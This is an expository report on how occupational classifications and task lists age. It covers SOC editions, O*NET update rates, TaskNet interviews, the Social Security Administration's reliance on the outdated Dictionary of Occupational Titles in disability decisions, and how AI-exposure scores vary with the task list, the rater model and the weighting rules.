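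**The work under a code changes** when people in the same occupation start doing different things, so *P(x|y)* changes. Suppose a collection contains 100 adverts for data scientists and 1,000 for accountants, and the programming language Python appears in 60% of the data scientist adverts and 2% of the accountant adverts. Of the 80 adverts that mention Python, 60 (75%) are for data scientists. If accountants begin to use Python and their 2% rises to 10%, then 160 adverts mention it and only 60 (37.5%) are for data scientists. A program that treats the word as a sign of a data scientist would now be wrong more often than right. Coders would still put the accountants under the same code, but a profile of the occupation written before the change would leave out part of their work.

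**The list changes** when a committee adds, merges or splits categories, which alters the set of possible values of *y*. This can happen even if nobody's work changes. A revision usually brings the list closer to current work, but it also creates a mismatch with every label and program that used the previous edition.

A fall in accuracy doesn't show which kind of drift caused it. Suppose the program in the nursing example scores 65% on the second sample. The change in mix alone would lower accuracy to 70%, so it explains 12 of the 17 points lost. The developer could then check whether the new labels use the same edition of the list as the old ones. If they do, the other five points were probably lost because the adverts within each occupation changed, or because a new team of coders settles doubtful cases differently.

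### Labels from an older edition

Suppose a developer tests a program on 100 adverts, with labels from an old project whose coders used the 2010 SOC. The program gives the correct 2018 code for every advert.

| Work in the advert | Adverts | 2010 code | 2018 code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurse | 60 | 29-1141 | 29-1141 |
| Developer of phone apps | 25 | 15-1132 | 15-1252 |
| Software tester | 15 | 15-1199 | 15-1253 |

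The program scores 60%, because only the nurses have the same code in both editions. A program trained on 2010 labels could score 100% on this test, even though it cannot output the current code for software testers.

A crosswalk between the editions fixes part of the problem. The 2010 edition had separate codes for developers of applications and developers of systems software (15-1133), which the 2018 edition merged into 15-1252. Converting both old codes to the new one raises the score to 85%.

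The testers' labels are harder to convert. The 2010 edition put testers in Computer Occupations, All Other, and the 2018 edition spread the members of that category over several codes. If the developer converts all the old labels to the new residual code, 15-1299, the program still loses 15 points for correct answers. Somebody would have to read those adverts again to relabel them. Converting the program's answers back to 2010 codes would fix the scoring for testers but not for app developers, since 15-1252 could stand for either of the two old codes.

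Language models can mix editions, presumably because they learned from documents of many different years. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its launch. They asked GPT-4o mini to assign each user an SOC code based on their profile. The prompt specified the format of the code but not the edition, and some of the codes came from an older version of O\*NET. The researchers corrected by hand the codes they couldn't match to the current database.

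That check finds retired codes such as 15-1132, but it misses outdated labels whose codes are still in use. For example, Statisticians have the code 15-2041 in both editions. O*NET used to list clinical data managers under that code and now lists them under Data Scientists. A model that followed the old arrangement would give a clinical data manager the code 15-2041, which would pass the check because it is still in use.

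Rauchfleisch and colleagues also checked a random sample of 200 users, of whom 66 had an identifiable occupation. Two of the researchers both judged the code reasonable in 89.4% of those cases. This is good evidence that the model usually found roughly the right kind of work, but weaker evidence about editions, since a reader could find the statisticians' code reasonable for someone who manages clinical data. The edition mattered because the researchers used the codes to look up how much writing, programming and mathematics each occupation requires.

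### Change inside occupations

Economists can separate changes in work caused by people moving between occupations from changes within the occupations themselves. Suppose half of all workers are clerks, who spend 60% of their time on routine tasks, and half are managers, who spend 20%. Routine tasks then take up 40% of all working time. Some years later, 40% of workers are clerks and 60% are managers. Clerks now spend 50% of their time on routine tasks and managers still spend 20%, so the total has fallen to 32%.

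If the clerks' work had not changed, the total would have been 36%. Half of the fall therefore comes from people moving and half from a change in what clerks do. An economist who used a single edition of the task descriptions for both years would miss the half that comes from changes in the work.

In *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues used the text of newspaper job adverts from 1960 to 2000 to measure how the tasks in each occupation changed in the United States. Changes within occupations explained at least as much of the decline in routine work as shifts between occupations did. The adverts came from newspapers in Boston and New York, so they are a better guide to office work than to farming. Employers may also have changed how they wrote adverts, which would look like a change in the work. But a continuous source avoids a serious problem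 with comparing official descriptions from different decades, whose writers followed different rules.

*Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) faced that problem when it compared the 1977 edition of the DOT with the 2018 release of O\*NET. The DOT had 114,873 task observations for 12,374 occupation codes, about nine per code, while O\*NET had 20,024 for 974 codes, about 21 per code. The two sources share neither task numbers nor exact wording, so the study had to match statements by meaning, and sometimes one statement matched several. It also had to convert both sets of codes to a common list of occupations, based on one by the economists David Autor and David Dorn. Only 302 occupations appeared in both sources.

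With so much conversion, some apparently new tasks are probably old ones that the DOT's analysts never wrote down. A strict matching rule would count a reworded task as one task lost and another gained, while a loose rule would hide real changes.

### The age of O*NET's entries

Each row of O*NET's task file gives the date when O*NET updated the data, how many people responded, and whether they were workers or experts. In the August 2025 release, the tasks of survey researchers are dated August 2025 and based on 26 experts. In an earlier release, the tasks of sheet metal workers were dated August 2023 and based on about 50 workers. The list for data scientists dates from 2020. By December 2026, these three sets of entries were therefore about one, three and six years old.

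The dates don't show when anyone wrote the task statements. For sheet metal workers, fastening seams with welds, bolts or rivets is task 5173, and marking out dimensions on material is task 20639. The numbering suggests that O*NET added the second much later, but both are dated August 2023. A recent date means that O*NET recently asked people about the task. The wording may still be old, and the list may leave out some of the work those people now do.

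O\*NET has been updating fewer occupations. Its release notes list new task ratings for 100 occupations in release 22.0 and 90 in release 28.0. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* gives 78 for what appears to be release 30.0, in August 2025. At that rate, a full round of updates would take almost twelve years, and if O\*NET worked through the occupations evenly, the average entry would be about six years old. It updates some occupations more often, so others have to wait longer.

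The number of tasks has also changed little. The file had 19,281 rows in release 28.1 and 18,797 in release 30.0, a fall of about 2.5%. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) counted 18,796 in release 30.2, and the current release has 18,838. Many tasks could have been replaced without changing these totals, but the list didn't grow as chatbots came into use.

O*NET can add some tasks between surveys. In release 29.3 it listed emerging drone tasks for 55 occupations, found with a new method that combines AI and experts. The next main release added or updated emerging tasks for 30 occupations. This is a quicker way to record a technology that O*NET has decided to look for, but it doesn't update an occupation's other tasks.

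Meisenbacher and colleagues point out that O\*NET's samples are small as well as infrequent. The 50 sheet metal workers may be enough to show that most people in the occupation install ducts, but they are less likely to reveal a new task that only one worker in a hundred does, since a sample of that size would include fewer than one such worker on average.

The age of the entries matters a lot to people who use O\*NET to study change. In *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) compared O\*NET's ratings of abilities, skills and knowledge from 2011 to 2025. For each occupation, they multiplied the required proficiency level by the importance of that ability, skill or area of knowledge. They compared the changes with progress in AI, which they measured partly by how well language models performed on 383 benchmarks.

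They found that, within an occupation, the capabilities closest to what AI had improved at tended to require more proficiency than before. But occupations that were more exposed to AI overall came to need a narrower range of capabilities. These findings suggest that jobs are becoming more specialised, but they are associations and don't show that AI caused the change.

Cantarella and colleagues consider O*NET particularly suitable for this work because its staff update it regularly, but each update covers only a small share of occupations. The benchmark data cover only 2023 to 2025, and O*NET's main releases in those years refreshed 90, 101 and 78 occupations, together fewer than a third of those with data. For most of the others, the yearly files probably repeat older ratings, so comparing them would show no change even if the work had changed a great deal. When O*NET does update an occupation,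 ten years of gradual change can appear to happen in one. Since analysts rate most of the skills and abilities, a change in their judgement could also look like a change in the work.

Job adverts can provide more frequent data on occupations. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) uses 750 million Chinese adverts to describe occupations month by month. It argues that a survey can describe the average state of an occupation but not what the occupation is turning into. Its vocabulary contains 20,721 requirements and 44,479 tasks, more than twice as many tasks as O\*NET's. It separates tasks from requirements because what a job involves and what an employer demands of applicants change in different ways.

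The larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily describe work better, because many of its entries may be slight variations on the same task. Adverts also cover only jobs that employers are trying to fill, so they miss a bookkeeper who has worked for one firm for fifteen years and now spends her mornings checking an AI system's entries.

### What workers told TaskNet

Asking workers what they do all day can also show what a list lacks. Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) did this for six occupations in *TaskNet*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They used an interview system that collected workers' accounts of their daily duties, put them into a standard form and combined them into one task list per occupation.

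EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports that researchers gathered 2,726 reports from 132 workers, about 22 per occupation, and reduced them to 202 task statements. Analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted all 202. Another 318 workers then gave 7,923 ratings of how relevant and important the tasks were.

O*NET 31.0 has 118 tasks for the same six occupations. Of TaskNet's 202 statements, 79 had no equivalent among those tasks, 58 revised an existing description, and the other 65 presumably matched one closely. The interviews matched only 75% of the 118 O*NET tasks. The remaining 30 or so may be obsolete, or they may be tasks that people do rarely or forget to mention. Interviews with 22 people per occupation could easily miss some of those.

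The researchers tested both lists on reports from workers whose accounts they had not used to build TaskNet. They also compared the lists with the activities in employers' job adverts.

| | O*NET 31.0 | TaskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements for the six occupations | 118 | 202 |
| Share of tasks covered in other workers' reports | 79% | 89% |
| Share of activities covered in job adverts | 70.2% | 72.5% |

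TaskNet cut the share of uncovered tasks from O*NET's 21% to 11% on the workers' reports, but only from 29.8% to 27.5% on the adverts. The gap is probably partly due to how the researchers collected the reports. The workers described their jobs in the same kind of interview as the people who supplied TaskNet's list, so their answers are likely to have a similar level of detail. The adverts are a more independent source.

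Adverts are also an imperfect test, because an employer advertising for a lawyer may not mention chasing colleagues for documents, though the lawyer may do it every day. If interviews are good at finding such tasks, a test against adverts would capture little of this advantage of TaskNet. The true improvement in coverage may be larger than 2.3 points, but the 10-point gain is probably too high an estimate of how much better TaskNet describes the work.

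The comparison is harder still because TaskNet has 71% more statements than O*NET for these occupations, and a longer list will usually cover more of what people mention. To find out whether the interviews also produced better statements, the researchers could compare O*NET with the 118 TaskNet statements that workers rated most important.

The acceptance of all 202 statements is useful evidence that they meet O\*NET's standards, but it isn't an outside check. Phil Lewis, who co-wrote TaskNet, is presumably the Phil Lewis of the National Center for O\*NET Development who co-wrote *An AI-Based Process for Content Tagging References in the O\*NET Reference List* (McKay, Putka and Lewis, 2026). O\*NET's own staff have little reason to exaggerate the gaps in their database, so I doubt this connection inflated the count of missing tasks.

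Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, adds that the acceptance was part of the research and doesn't mean that O\*NET has published the statements. He also notes that AI software processed the interviews and could have introduced errors when it summarised or merged what people reported.

Six occupations are too few to support an estimate for the other 900 or so. O*NET's entries vary in age and in how many people they are based on, so the number of missing tasks presumably varies too. A study of six occupations with old entries would probably find more missing tasks than a study of six that O*NET had just surveyed.

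Some of the 79 missing tasks may be decades-old duties that O*NET never recorded. According to EconoTimes, a research post by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train AI models, attributed only five new or changed tasks to the adoption of AI. They included designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing legal material written by AI. Even if all five are among the 137 tasks that TaskNet added or revised, they make up less than 4% of that total.

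Most of the gap therefore seems to come from other changes in the work or from tasks that O*NET left out from the start. Either way, the database is incomplete, and the revised lists raised some estimates of AI exposure and lowered others. A single round of interviews can't show how much of the gap is drift, because it can't show how complete O*NET's lists used to be. Repeating the interviews in the same six occupations in a few years would measure drift more directly, since both lists would come from the same method.

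## Disability decisions made with an old list of jobs

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) still uses the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) to help decide who gets disability benefits, although the Department of Labor stopped updating it in 1991. These benefits go to people whose health prevents them from working. If an applicant can't do their old job, SSA asks whether they could do a different one, and it looks for that job mainly in the DOT. An outdated entry can therefore lead SSA to deny someone benefits.

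SSA runs two disability programmes, one for people who have paid enough in payroll taxes and one for people with little money. Together they pay $14 billion a month to 10.6 million people aged 18 to 64, according to *The Physical Exertion Requirements of Unskilled Work*.

### The five steps

Both programmes use the same test for adults, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) describes in detail.

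| Step | Question | Result | Use of the DOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the person earn more than a set amount ($1,620 a month for most people in 2025)? | If yes, not disabled | None |
| 2 | Does the person have a severe impairment that should last at least a year or end in death? | If no, not disabled | None |
| 3 | Does the impairment match one on SSA's medical list? | If yes, disabled | None |
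| 4 | Can the person still do work they did in the past five years? | If yes, not disabled | Gives the usual demands of that work |
| 5 | Could the person adjust to other work that exists in significant numbers in the country? | If yes, not disabled; if no, disabled | Supplies the other work and its demands |

After step 3, officials assess the most the person can still do in a full working week. They consider strength, such as how much the person can lift, and other abilities such as stooping, seeing and following instructions.

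At step 5, SSA has to show that suitable work exists. The work doesn't have to be near the person's home, and there doesn't have to be a vacancy or an employer who would hire them. This step accounted for 35.8% of denials in the insurance programme in 2022 and 44.2% of adult denials in the other programme.

### Denials that name no job

SSA settles many step 5 cases with tables called the grids, which it adopted in 1978. Each row combines a strength level with an age group, education level and type of work experience, and gives a decision. A 56-year-old who left school after tenth grade, has done only unskilled work and can now do only sedentary work counts as disabled under the grids. A 40-year-old with the same strength limit and work history does not, even if they can't read.

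The second decision assumes that the country has enough unskilled sedentary jobs. SSA recognises about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations, a number it took from a 1966 supplement to the DOT's third edition, whose ratings of women's work drew much criticism. The number doesn't show how many people work in those occupations.

When SSA denies a claim under the grids, it does not name a particular job that the claimant could dispute. In Heckler v. Campbell (1983), the Supreme Court allowed SSA to settle by regulation whether suitable jobs exist, so it does not have to prove this in each case.

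### What vocational experts add

The grids decide a case only if the person matches a row exactly. Someone who can sit all day but has lost the use of one hand matches no row. In such cases, which are more common than exact matches, officials use the grids as a guide and can usually justify a denial by naming three occupations the person could do. At an appeal hearing, the judge typically describes a person with the claimant's limits and asks a vocational expert what work that person could do and how many such jobs there are.

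The DOT can't be used to answer the question about numbers because it doesn't include counts of workers. Federal agencies count workers by SOC code. The DOT has 12,761 titles, according to *Vocational Testimony in Disability Adjudication*, or about 15 for each of the SOC's 867 codes. If a code covers 30,000 workers and 15 DOT titles, an expert who divides the workers equally will report 2,000 jobs for every title, including any that employers abandoned decades ago. In Chavez v. Berryhill (2018), a federal appeals court sent a case back because nobody had explained why this method was reliable. SSA sets no minimum for a "significant" number of jobs.

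Claimants can't always check an expert's figures. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker with a degenerative spinal disease, hepatitis C and depression, was told at his hearing that he could have worked as a bench assembler or a sorter. The expert estimated that the country had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs. She said her figures came partly from surveys she had done, which she declined to hand over because they were in confidential client files. The judge accepted her evidence and found Biestek disabled only from the age of 50, when SSA's rules begin to treat age as a serious obstacle to changing work.

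The Supreme Court upheld that decision by six votes to three in Biestek v. Berryhill (2019). It ruled that an expert's refusal to share private data doesn't automatically stop the testimony from counting as "substantial evidence", the standard courts use when they review SSA's decisions. Judges have to weigh each refusal on its facts. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought an expert's unsupported testimony was not enough when she had the data and withheld it. Although the case wasn't about the age of the DOT, it makes experts a less dependable remedy for the DOT's faults, since claimants may be unable to see how the experts arrived at their numbers.

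### Jobs that had nearly disappeared

Most DOT entries date from 1977, and the rest are at least 35 years old. Government Executive's *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after agency drops regulatory overhaul* (2025) cites microfilm processor as a job that few people still do but that can lead to a denial. SSA has known since at least 2011 that some entries might be obsolete, according to NOSSCR's *Update on Obsolete Jobs (Again)*. NOSSCR is an association of claimants' representatives, so it has an interest in the matter, but courts have reached similar conclusions about several of the same jobs, including addresser, who addresses envelopes by hand or typewriter, and tube operator, who sends documents through pneumatic tubes.

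In June 2024, the Social Security Administration (SSA) told its officials to stop using 114 occupations from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) to justify denials at step 5. SSA's *Isolated Occupations We Will Not Use to Support a “Not Disabled” Finding* explains how it chose them. SSA searched federal employment figures for 2020 to 2022 for Standard Occupational Classification occupations with fewer than 1,000 employees in each of nine regions of the country. It found 35, each with fewer than 9,000 employees nationally, and used a crosswalk to find the matching DOT titles.

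The resulting list includes telegraphers and motion picture projectionists. It also includes astronomers and oral surgeons, whose occupations are small but not obsolete, and livestock ranchers. Ranchers may be on the list because the survey of employers misses the self-employed, or because the crosswalk grouped them with a smaller occupation.

At the same time, the Social Security Administration (SSA) restricted the use of 13 more occupations that courts had questioned. Its *Guidance Regarding the Citation of Certain Occupations at Step Five*, revised in January 2025, lists them. Besides addresser and tube operator, they include nut sorter, microfilm processor and dance hall host. Officials can still cite these jobs, but only if an expert shows that the claimant could do the work as employers now organise it and that enough of it exists. Another of the 13 is surveillance-system monitor. People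 still watch security screens for a living, so the doubt about this job is probably about whether the old description fits the present work.

None of these 13 occupations is among the 114. SSA's method could find only SOC codes with few workers, so it missed any obsolete DOT title that shared a code with common jobs. Judges and lawyers found the 13 by asking about particular jobs. NOSSCR's *Two New Emergency Messages Address Reliance on Some Isolated and Obsolete Jobs* adds that officials had seldom cited the 114. It also lists other doubtful jobs that experts and state agencies still cite, such as a page who leads visitors on tours.

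Neither instruction stops officials from using an obsolete job at step 4. In Barnhart v. Thomas (2003), the Supreme Court let SSA deny benefits to a former elevator operator because she could still do that work, whether or not the job still existed in significant numbers. The rule affects fewer people now that SSA considers five years of past work instead of fifteen. Both instructions had a retention date of 28 May 2026, and it is unclear whether SSA has renewed them.

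### The survey meant to replace the DOT

SSA has paid the Bureau of Labor Statistics since 2012 to develop the Occupational Requirements Survey. The Bureau's staff interview employers, often in the human resources department, about the lifting, sitting, training and working conditions in each job, and about mental demands such as the pace of work, which the DOT doesn't cover. The Bureau's *Supporting Statement for the Occupational Requirements Survey* explains that employers can describe what a job requires, whereas a worker may have adapted the job to suit their own skills. This matters to SSA because it wants to know whether a different person could do the job.

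The survey's second wave ended in 2023 and produced results for 477 occupations from about 60,000 workplaces, according to the Social Security Administration's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project*. In 2025, 30.3% of civilian workers had sedentary jobs, according to preliminary third-wave results in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*. This figure doesn't show whether the grids' assumption about sedentary work still holds, because many of those jobs, such as software developer and lawyer, take years of training.

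The Social Security Administration (SSA) has had the second-wave results since February 2024 but still uses the DOT. It says it also needs new software and new regulations, but it paused work on the software in 2021 and in November 2025 dropped the planned rule that would have brought in the new data. SSA's *Supplemental Security Income Program*, part of its budget request for 2027, schedules the final third-wave results for fiscal year 2032 but gives no date for using any of the survey in disability decisions, and SSA does not appear to have set one since. Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 SSA updated its instructions for people who can do only some sedentary work. Officials still have to judge how far a person's limits shrink the "occupational base", the grids' term for the set of unskilled occupations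 at each strength level.

The replacement data are ageing too. After the Bureau's research suggested that updates every five to ten years would be enough, SSA and the Bureau extended the third wave from five years to eight to save money. Collection began in August 2023, so the oldest answers will be more than eight years old when the final results appear. The next edition of the SOC is due in 2028, partway through the wave, so someone will probably have to convert the codes again.

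### Why SSA still uses the DOT

The simplest explanation is that SSA's regulations depend on the DOT. Their definitions of sedentary, light and medium work come from it, and they list it as a reliable source that officials can use without proving its accuracy each time. The DOT also gives each title one strength rating, which hides differences within an occupation that the new survey reports. If 40% of an occupation's workers did light work and 60% did medium work, SSA would need a rule for whether a person limited to light work could do that occupation.

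O*NET, the Department of Labor's successor to the DOT, could not replace it in disability decisions. The Department designed O*NET for people exploring careers, and it doesn't measure strength in the way SSA's rules require. SSA also found that O*NET lacked the information on mental demands that these decisions need.

Money is a weaker explanation. SSA committed $342.3 million to occupational data between 2012 and 2025, which is less than one day's disability payments. But the money comes from a much smaller research budget, and it makes up 58% of that budget's commitments to current projects. In 2018, SSA expected each further wave to cost about $167 million.

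Politics probably did more to stop the 2025 rule. The rule would also have changed how SSA treats age, and critics expected hundreds of thousands of people to lose benefits. Michelle Spadafore, a lawyer for disability claimants in New York, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that cancelling the rule was worth a delay in updating the data. Supporters argued that people with disabilities could do new kinds of desk work and that people were living longer. Weaver (2025), in *Social Security Disability Needs New Data, Not New Policies*, argues that these disputes have obscured the simpler point that SSA should stop using data from the 1970s.

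The two issues may be hard to separate, because new data would change who qualifies even if SSA left the rules on age alone. Some people would newly qualify because SSA could no longer deny them benefits by citing jobs that have disappeared, while others would stop qualifying because they could do modern jobs that the DOT omits. SSA has published no estimate of the size of either group, so neither side can be sure what it would be agreeing to.

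### Lessons for automated systems

SSA's budget request also includes research in 2027 on AI tools to help with disability decisions. If one of these tools learned from past cases to name three DOT occupations for each denial, it would learn that "addresser" was a good answer, because experts gave that answer for years. Tests on past cases would not reveal the mistake, just as they would not for a program trained on the DOT's old ratings. A check based on SOC employment figures would also miss it, as SSA's own check did.

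Replacing the list of codes would not be enough to correct such a system. The old list also shaped the grids and the definitions of strength, and its influence could similarly remain in an automated system's scoring rules or in the past decisions used to train it. Appeals would reveal only some of the errors, such as denials based on jobs that have vanished, because people who receive benefits when the DOT omits a job they could do have no reason to complain. This probably helps to explain why the courts found so many obsolete jobs and did much less about missing ones.

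In a disability hearing, a claimant's lawyer can ask an expert whether anyone still addresses envelopes by typewriter, and the judge can reject the answer. A program that can only choose from the DOT has no such safeguard unless its designers add one. Even with this safeguard, SSA took at least 13 years after the first warnings to restrict the doubtful jobs. The safeguard also worked best for people who appealed and had someone to ask the right questions.

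Software would make some corrections easier. Once SSA banned a job title, a program could stop citing it in every case that day. It could also record each occupation it cited. Weaver wants Congress to ask SSA which occupations its denials currently rely on and how often experts use the new survey. An automated system could routinely report the occupations.

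## Measuring AI's effect on work with official task lists

Unlike the Social Security Administration, researchers who study AI's effect on work can choose their occupational data, and most choose O\*NET. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 core studies for the centre that runs O\*NET, and 16 of them used O\*NET data.

O\*NET's occupation codes can be matched to official figures on employment and pay. Researchers can therefore score its tasks and then estimate, without interviewing anyone, how many people do the affected work and what they earn, but they can't score tasks that are missing from the list.

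A final score can be wrong because of the task list, the person or model that rated the tasks, or the rule for combining the ratings. Researchers can often find out which by changing one and keeping the other two the same.

### How an exposure score works

The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. Their scoring guide rates each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. A task is E1 if a chatbot alone could do this, E2 if it would also take software built around the model, E3 if it would take the ability to interpret images, and E0 if none of these would be enough.

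GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 tasks, and people labelled some of those tasks and 2,087 of O\*NET's broader work activities. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) report in *Nine Raters, One Index* that GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of the activities.

The labels then become numbers. E0 counts as 0 and E1 as 1. The middle version of the score, called beta, gives half credit to tasks that need extra software or image reading. A stricter version, alpha, gives them nothing, and a more generous one, zeta, gives them full credit. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores:

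occupation's score = sum of (task weight × task score) ÷ sum of task weights

Core tasks have twice the weight of supplemental ones. Suppose O\*NET listed five tasks for legal assistants, three of them core:

| Task | Weight | Label | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft routine letters to clients | 2 | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search the firm's old case files | 2 | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
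| Accompany clients to court | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check invoices in the firm's accounting system | 1 | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Deliver papers to the courthouse | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupation's score | | | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

For beta, the sum is 2 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5, and 3.5 ÷ 8 is about 0.44. This is a weighted average of labels, and the weights ignore how long each task takes, so it doesn't mean that AI could take over 44% of the job. If legal assistants spent half the week at court, a fifth of it on case files and a tenth on each of the other tasks, weighting by time would lower beta to 0.25.

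Researchers weight tasks differently. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* gives every task the same weight, which would make the legal assistants' beta 0.40. *Who Counts as Exposed?* weights tasks by their share of working time, which it estimates from workers' answers to O\*NET's questions about how often they do each task.

The credit given to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software matters even more. For *Who Counts as Exposed?*, seven models rated every O\*NET task again under an updated rubric, and the researchers adjusted the results to fit records of how people use Claude. With half credit, this index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores did, but with no credit it counted more. The researchers conclude that no data can settle how much credit to give a speed-up that depends on software that doesn't exist yet. The uncertainty is therefore not the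 fault of the list or the rater, and readers can judge its effect only if a study reports results for several levels of credit.

The 2023 scores have also aged, because assistants that browse the web and work in office programs are now common, and some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 no longer do. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that the original paper discussed its limits, but that people who reuse the scores often leave these caveats out. The paper's main findings were that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% had at least half. According to the AI company Cohere (2026), these findings have been cited by the IMF, the OECD and proposals in the US Senate.

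### Matching conversations to tasks

Exposure scores estimate what people could do with AI, while usage mapping starts from what they already do with it. Anthropic has a language model sort people's conversations with Claude into O\*NET's tasks, working down from broad groups to single task statements. The simplest result for an occupation is the share of its listed tasks that appear in the conversations.

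Microsoft's researchers match conversations with its Copilot chatbot to O\*NET's intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks. They classify each conversation twice, once by the user's goal and once by the chatbot's action. If someone asks how to mend a leaking tap, the goal is to repair it and the action is to give advice. According to Putka and colleagues, Microsoft's score for an occupation also reflects how often the chatbot succeeds and how much of the activity it covers.

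Anthropic has since published a measure called observed exposure. A task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in the work-related traffic and has a beta of at least 0.5 in *GPTs are GPTs*. Tasks that qualify score between 0.5 and 1. Conversations in which Claude does the whole task count fully, and those in which a person works on it with Claude count half. Anthropic then averages the task scores for each occupation, weighted by the estimated time that workers spend on each task. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the data came from August and November 2025 and covered 17,998 tasks.

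For legal assistants, drafting letters would probably pass both tests. If they usually worked on the letters with Claude, the task would score 0.5. Searching case files would pass the beta test but could score zero, because a firm may use specialist legal software whose traffic Anthropic can't see. With the letters taking a tenth of the week, the occupation's observed exposure would be 0.05, a fifth of its time-weighted beta.

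Only 7.6% of the tasks that *Who Counts as Exposed?* matched to Anthropic's data had an observed exposure above zero. A zero may mean that nobody uses AI for the task, that people use another company's product for it, or that GPT-4 labelled it E0 in 2023. A task with that label has an observed exposure of zero however often people use Claude for it.

Observed exposure is therefore a poor independent check on exposure scores, although researchers use it as one. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the same objection to a hybrid score that combines estimates of what AI could do with records of use.

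Each AI company also sees only its own customers. When *Who Counts as Exposed?* adjusted its ratings to fit Claude usage, exposure moved towards higher-paid occupations, probably in part because of who uses Claude. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports a finding by the economist Michelle Yin and Burhan Ogut that the choice of AI platform used to measure exposure can shift estimates of employment effects by 42% to 93%.

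### The same tasks with different raters

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, kept O\*NET's task list and the 2023 rubric and changed only the model that did the rating, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Any difference between the scores therefore had to come from the model.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels and that average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. According to Northwestern University, 3% of occupations counted as high-risk under one model and 51% under another.

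The two ranges are easy to mix up. Yin's own opinion article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Those figures are almost certainly averages, because the working paper's abstract describes a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure, which matches the ratio of 0.51 to 0.14.

The gap between AI raters can be even wider for single occupations. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50% and Claude as 80%. The choice of rater also changed a finding about employment. US counties with more exposed workers had significantly lower employment when one model's scores were used, but with another's the estimate was positive and too uncertain to count as a finding.

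Two other teams tested several raters. Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate 1,100 pairs of tasks and occupational groups. Their tasks came from a British survey of workers, so rater disagreement is not limited to O\*NET. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used O\*NET's tasks but asked how easily an AI system could learn each one through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and feedback.

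| Study | Raters | Agreement | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 | Same label for 57–73% of tasks | Mean exposure 0.14 to 0.51 |
| Henseke and colleagues | Nine models from three companies | Rank correlation between jobs' scores 0.74–0.92 | Share of British jobs above 0.5: under 0.1% to 38% |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 | Correlation between occupations' scores about 0.97 with the main rater | Mean score 29.0 to 33.1 out of 100 |

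Henseke and colleagues' raters put jobs in a similar order but disagreed about how exposed those jobs were to AI. A cut-off can turn modest disagreements like this into very large ones. If one rater gave ten occupations scores between 0.45 and 0.49 and another scored each 0.06 higher, the share above 0.5 would rise from none to all, though the order would be the same. Henseke and colleagues therefore use each worker's rank rather than the score. Yin says her team's models differed even in their rankings, so using ranks does not fully solve the problem.

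In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's study, the models rating tasks first decided whether each task needed a physical body, and scored it zero if it did. About 44% of tasks scored zero for this reason, and the models agreed on this step for about 95% of tasks. This may explain the study's high agreement, since any raters that can tell physical work from desk work will produce a fairly high correlation across the whole economy. Newer models and a more detailed rubric may also have helped.

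A single model's labels can also vary. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, changed over 20% of the labels. Henseke and colleagues found that rerunning a model barely changed the ranking of jobs. Both findings can be true because random mistakes about single tasks partly cancel when researchers average them over a whole job.

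When Mouchel and colleagues gave the models news reports and research abstracts about AI along with each task, fewer than 1.6% of labels changed with the models' temperature setting. When the added material changed a label, judges preferred the new one in over 72% of cases. The material makes the labels easier to check, but news coverage of AI can be too optimistic, and models that read the same articles could all make the same mistake.

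Henseke and colleagues describe the general problem with a formula:

rating = true exposure + error shared by all raters + this rater's own bias + random error

Yin and colleagues averaged the ratings of nine AI models, which raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96 because the models' biases and random errors partly cancel. Averaging does not remove errors that all nine models share, which they think are likely because the method uses AI models to judge what AI models can do.

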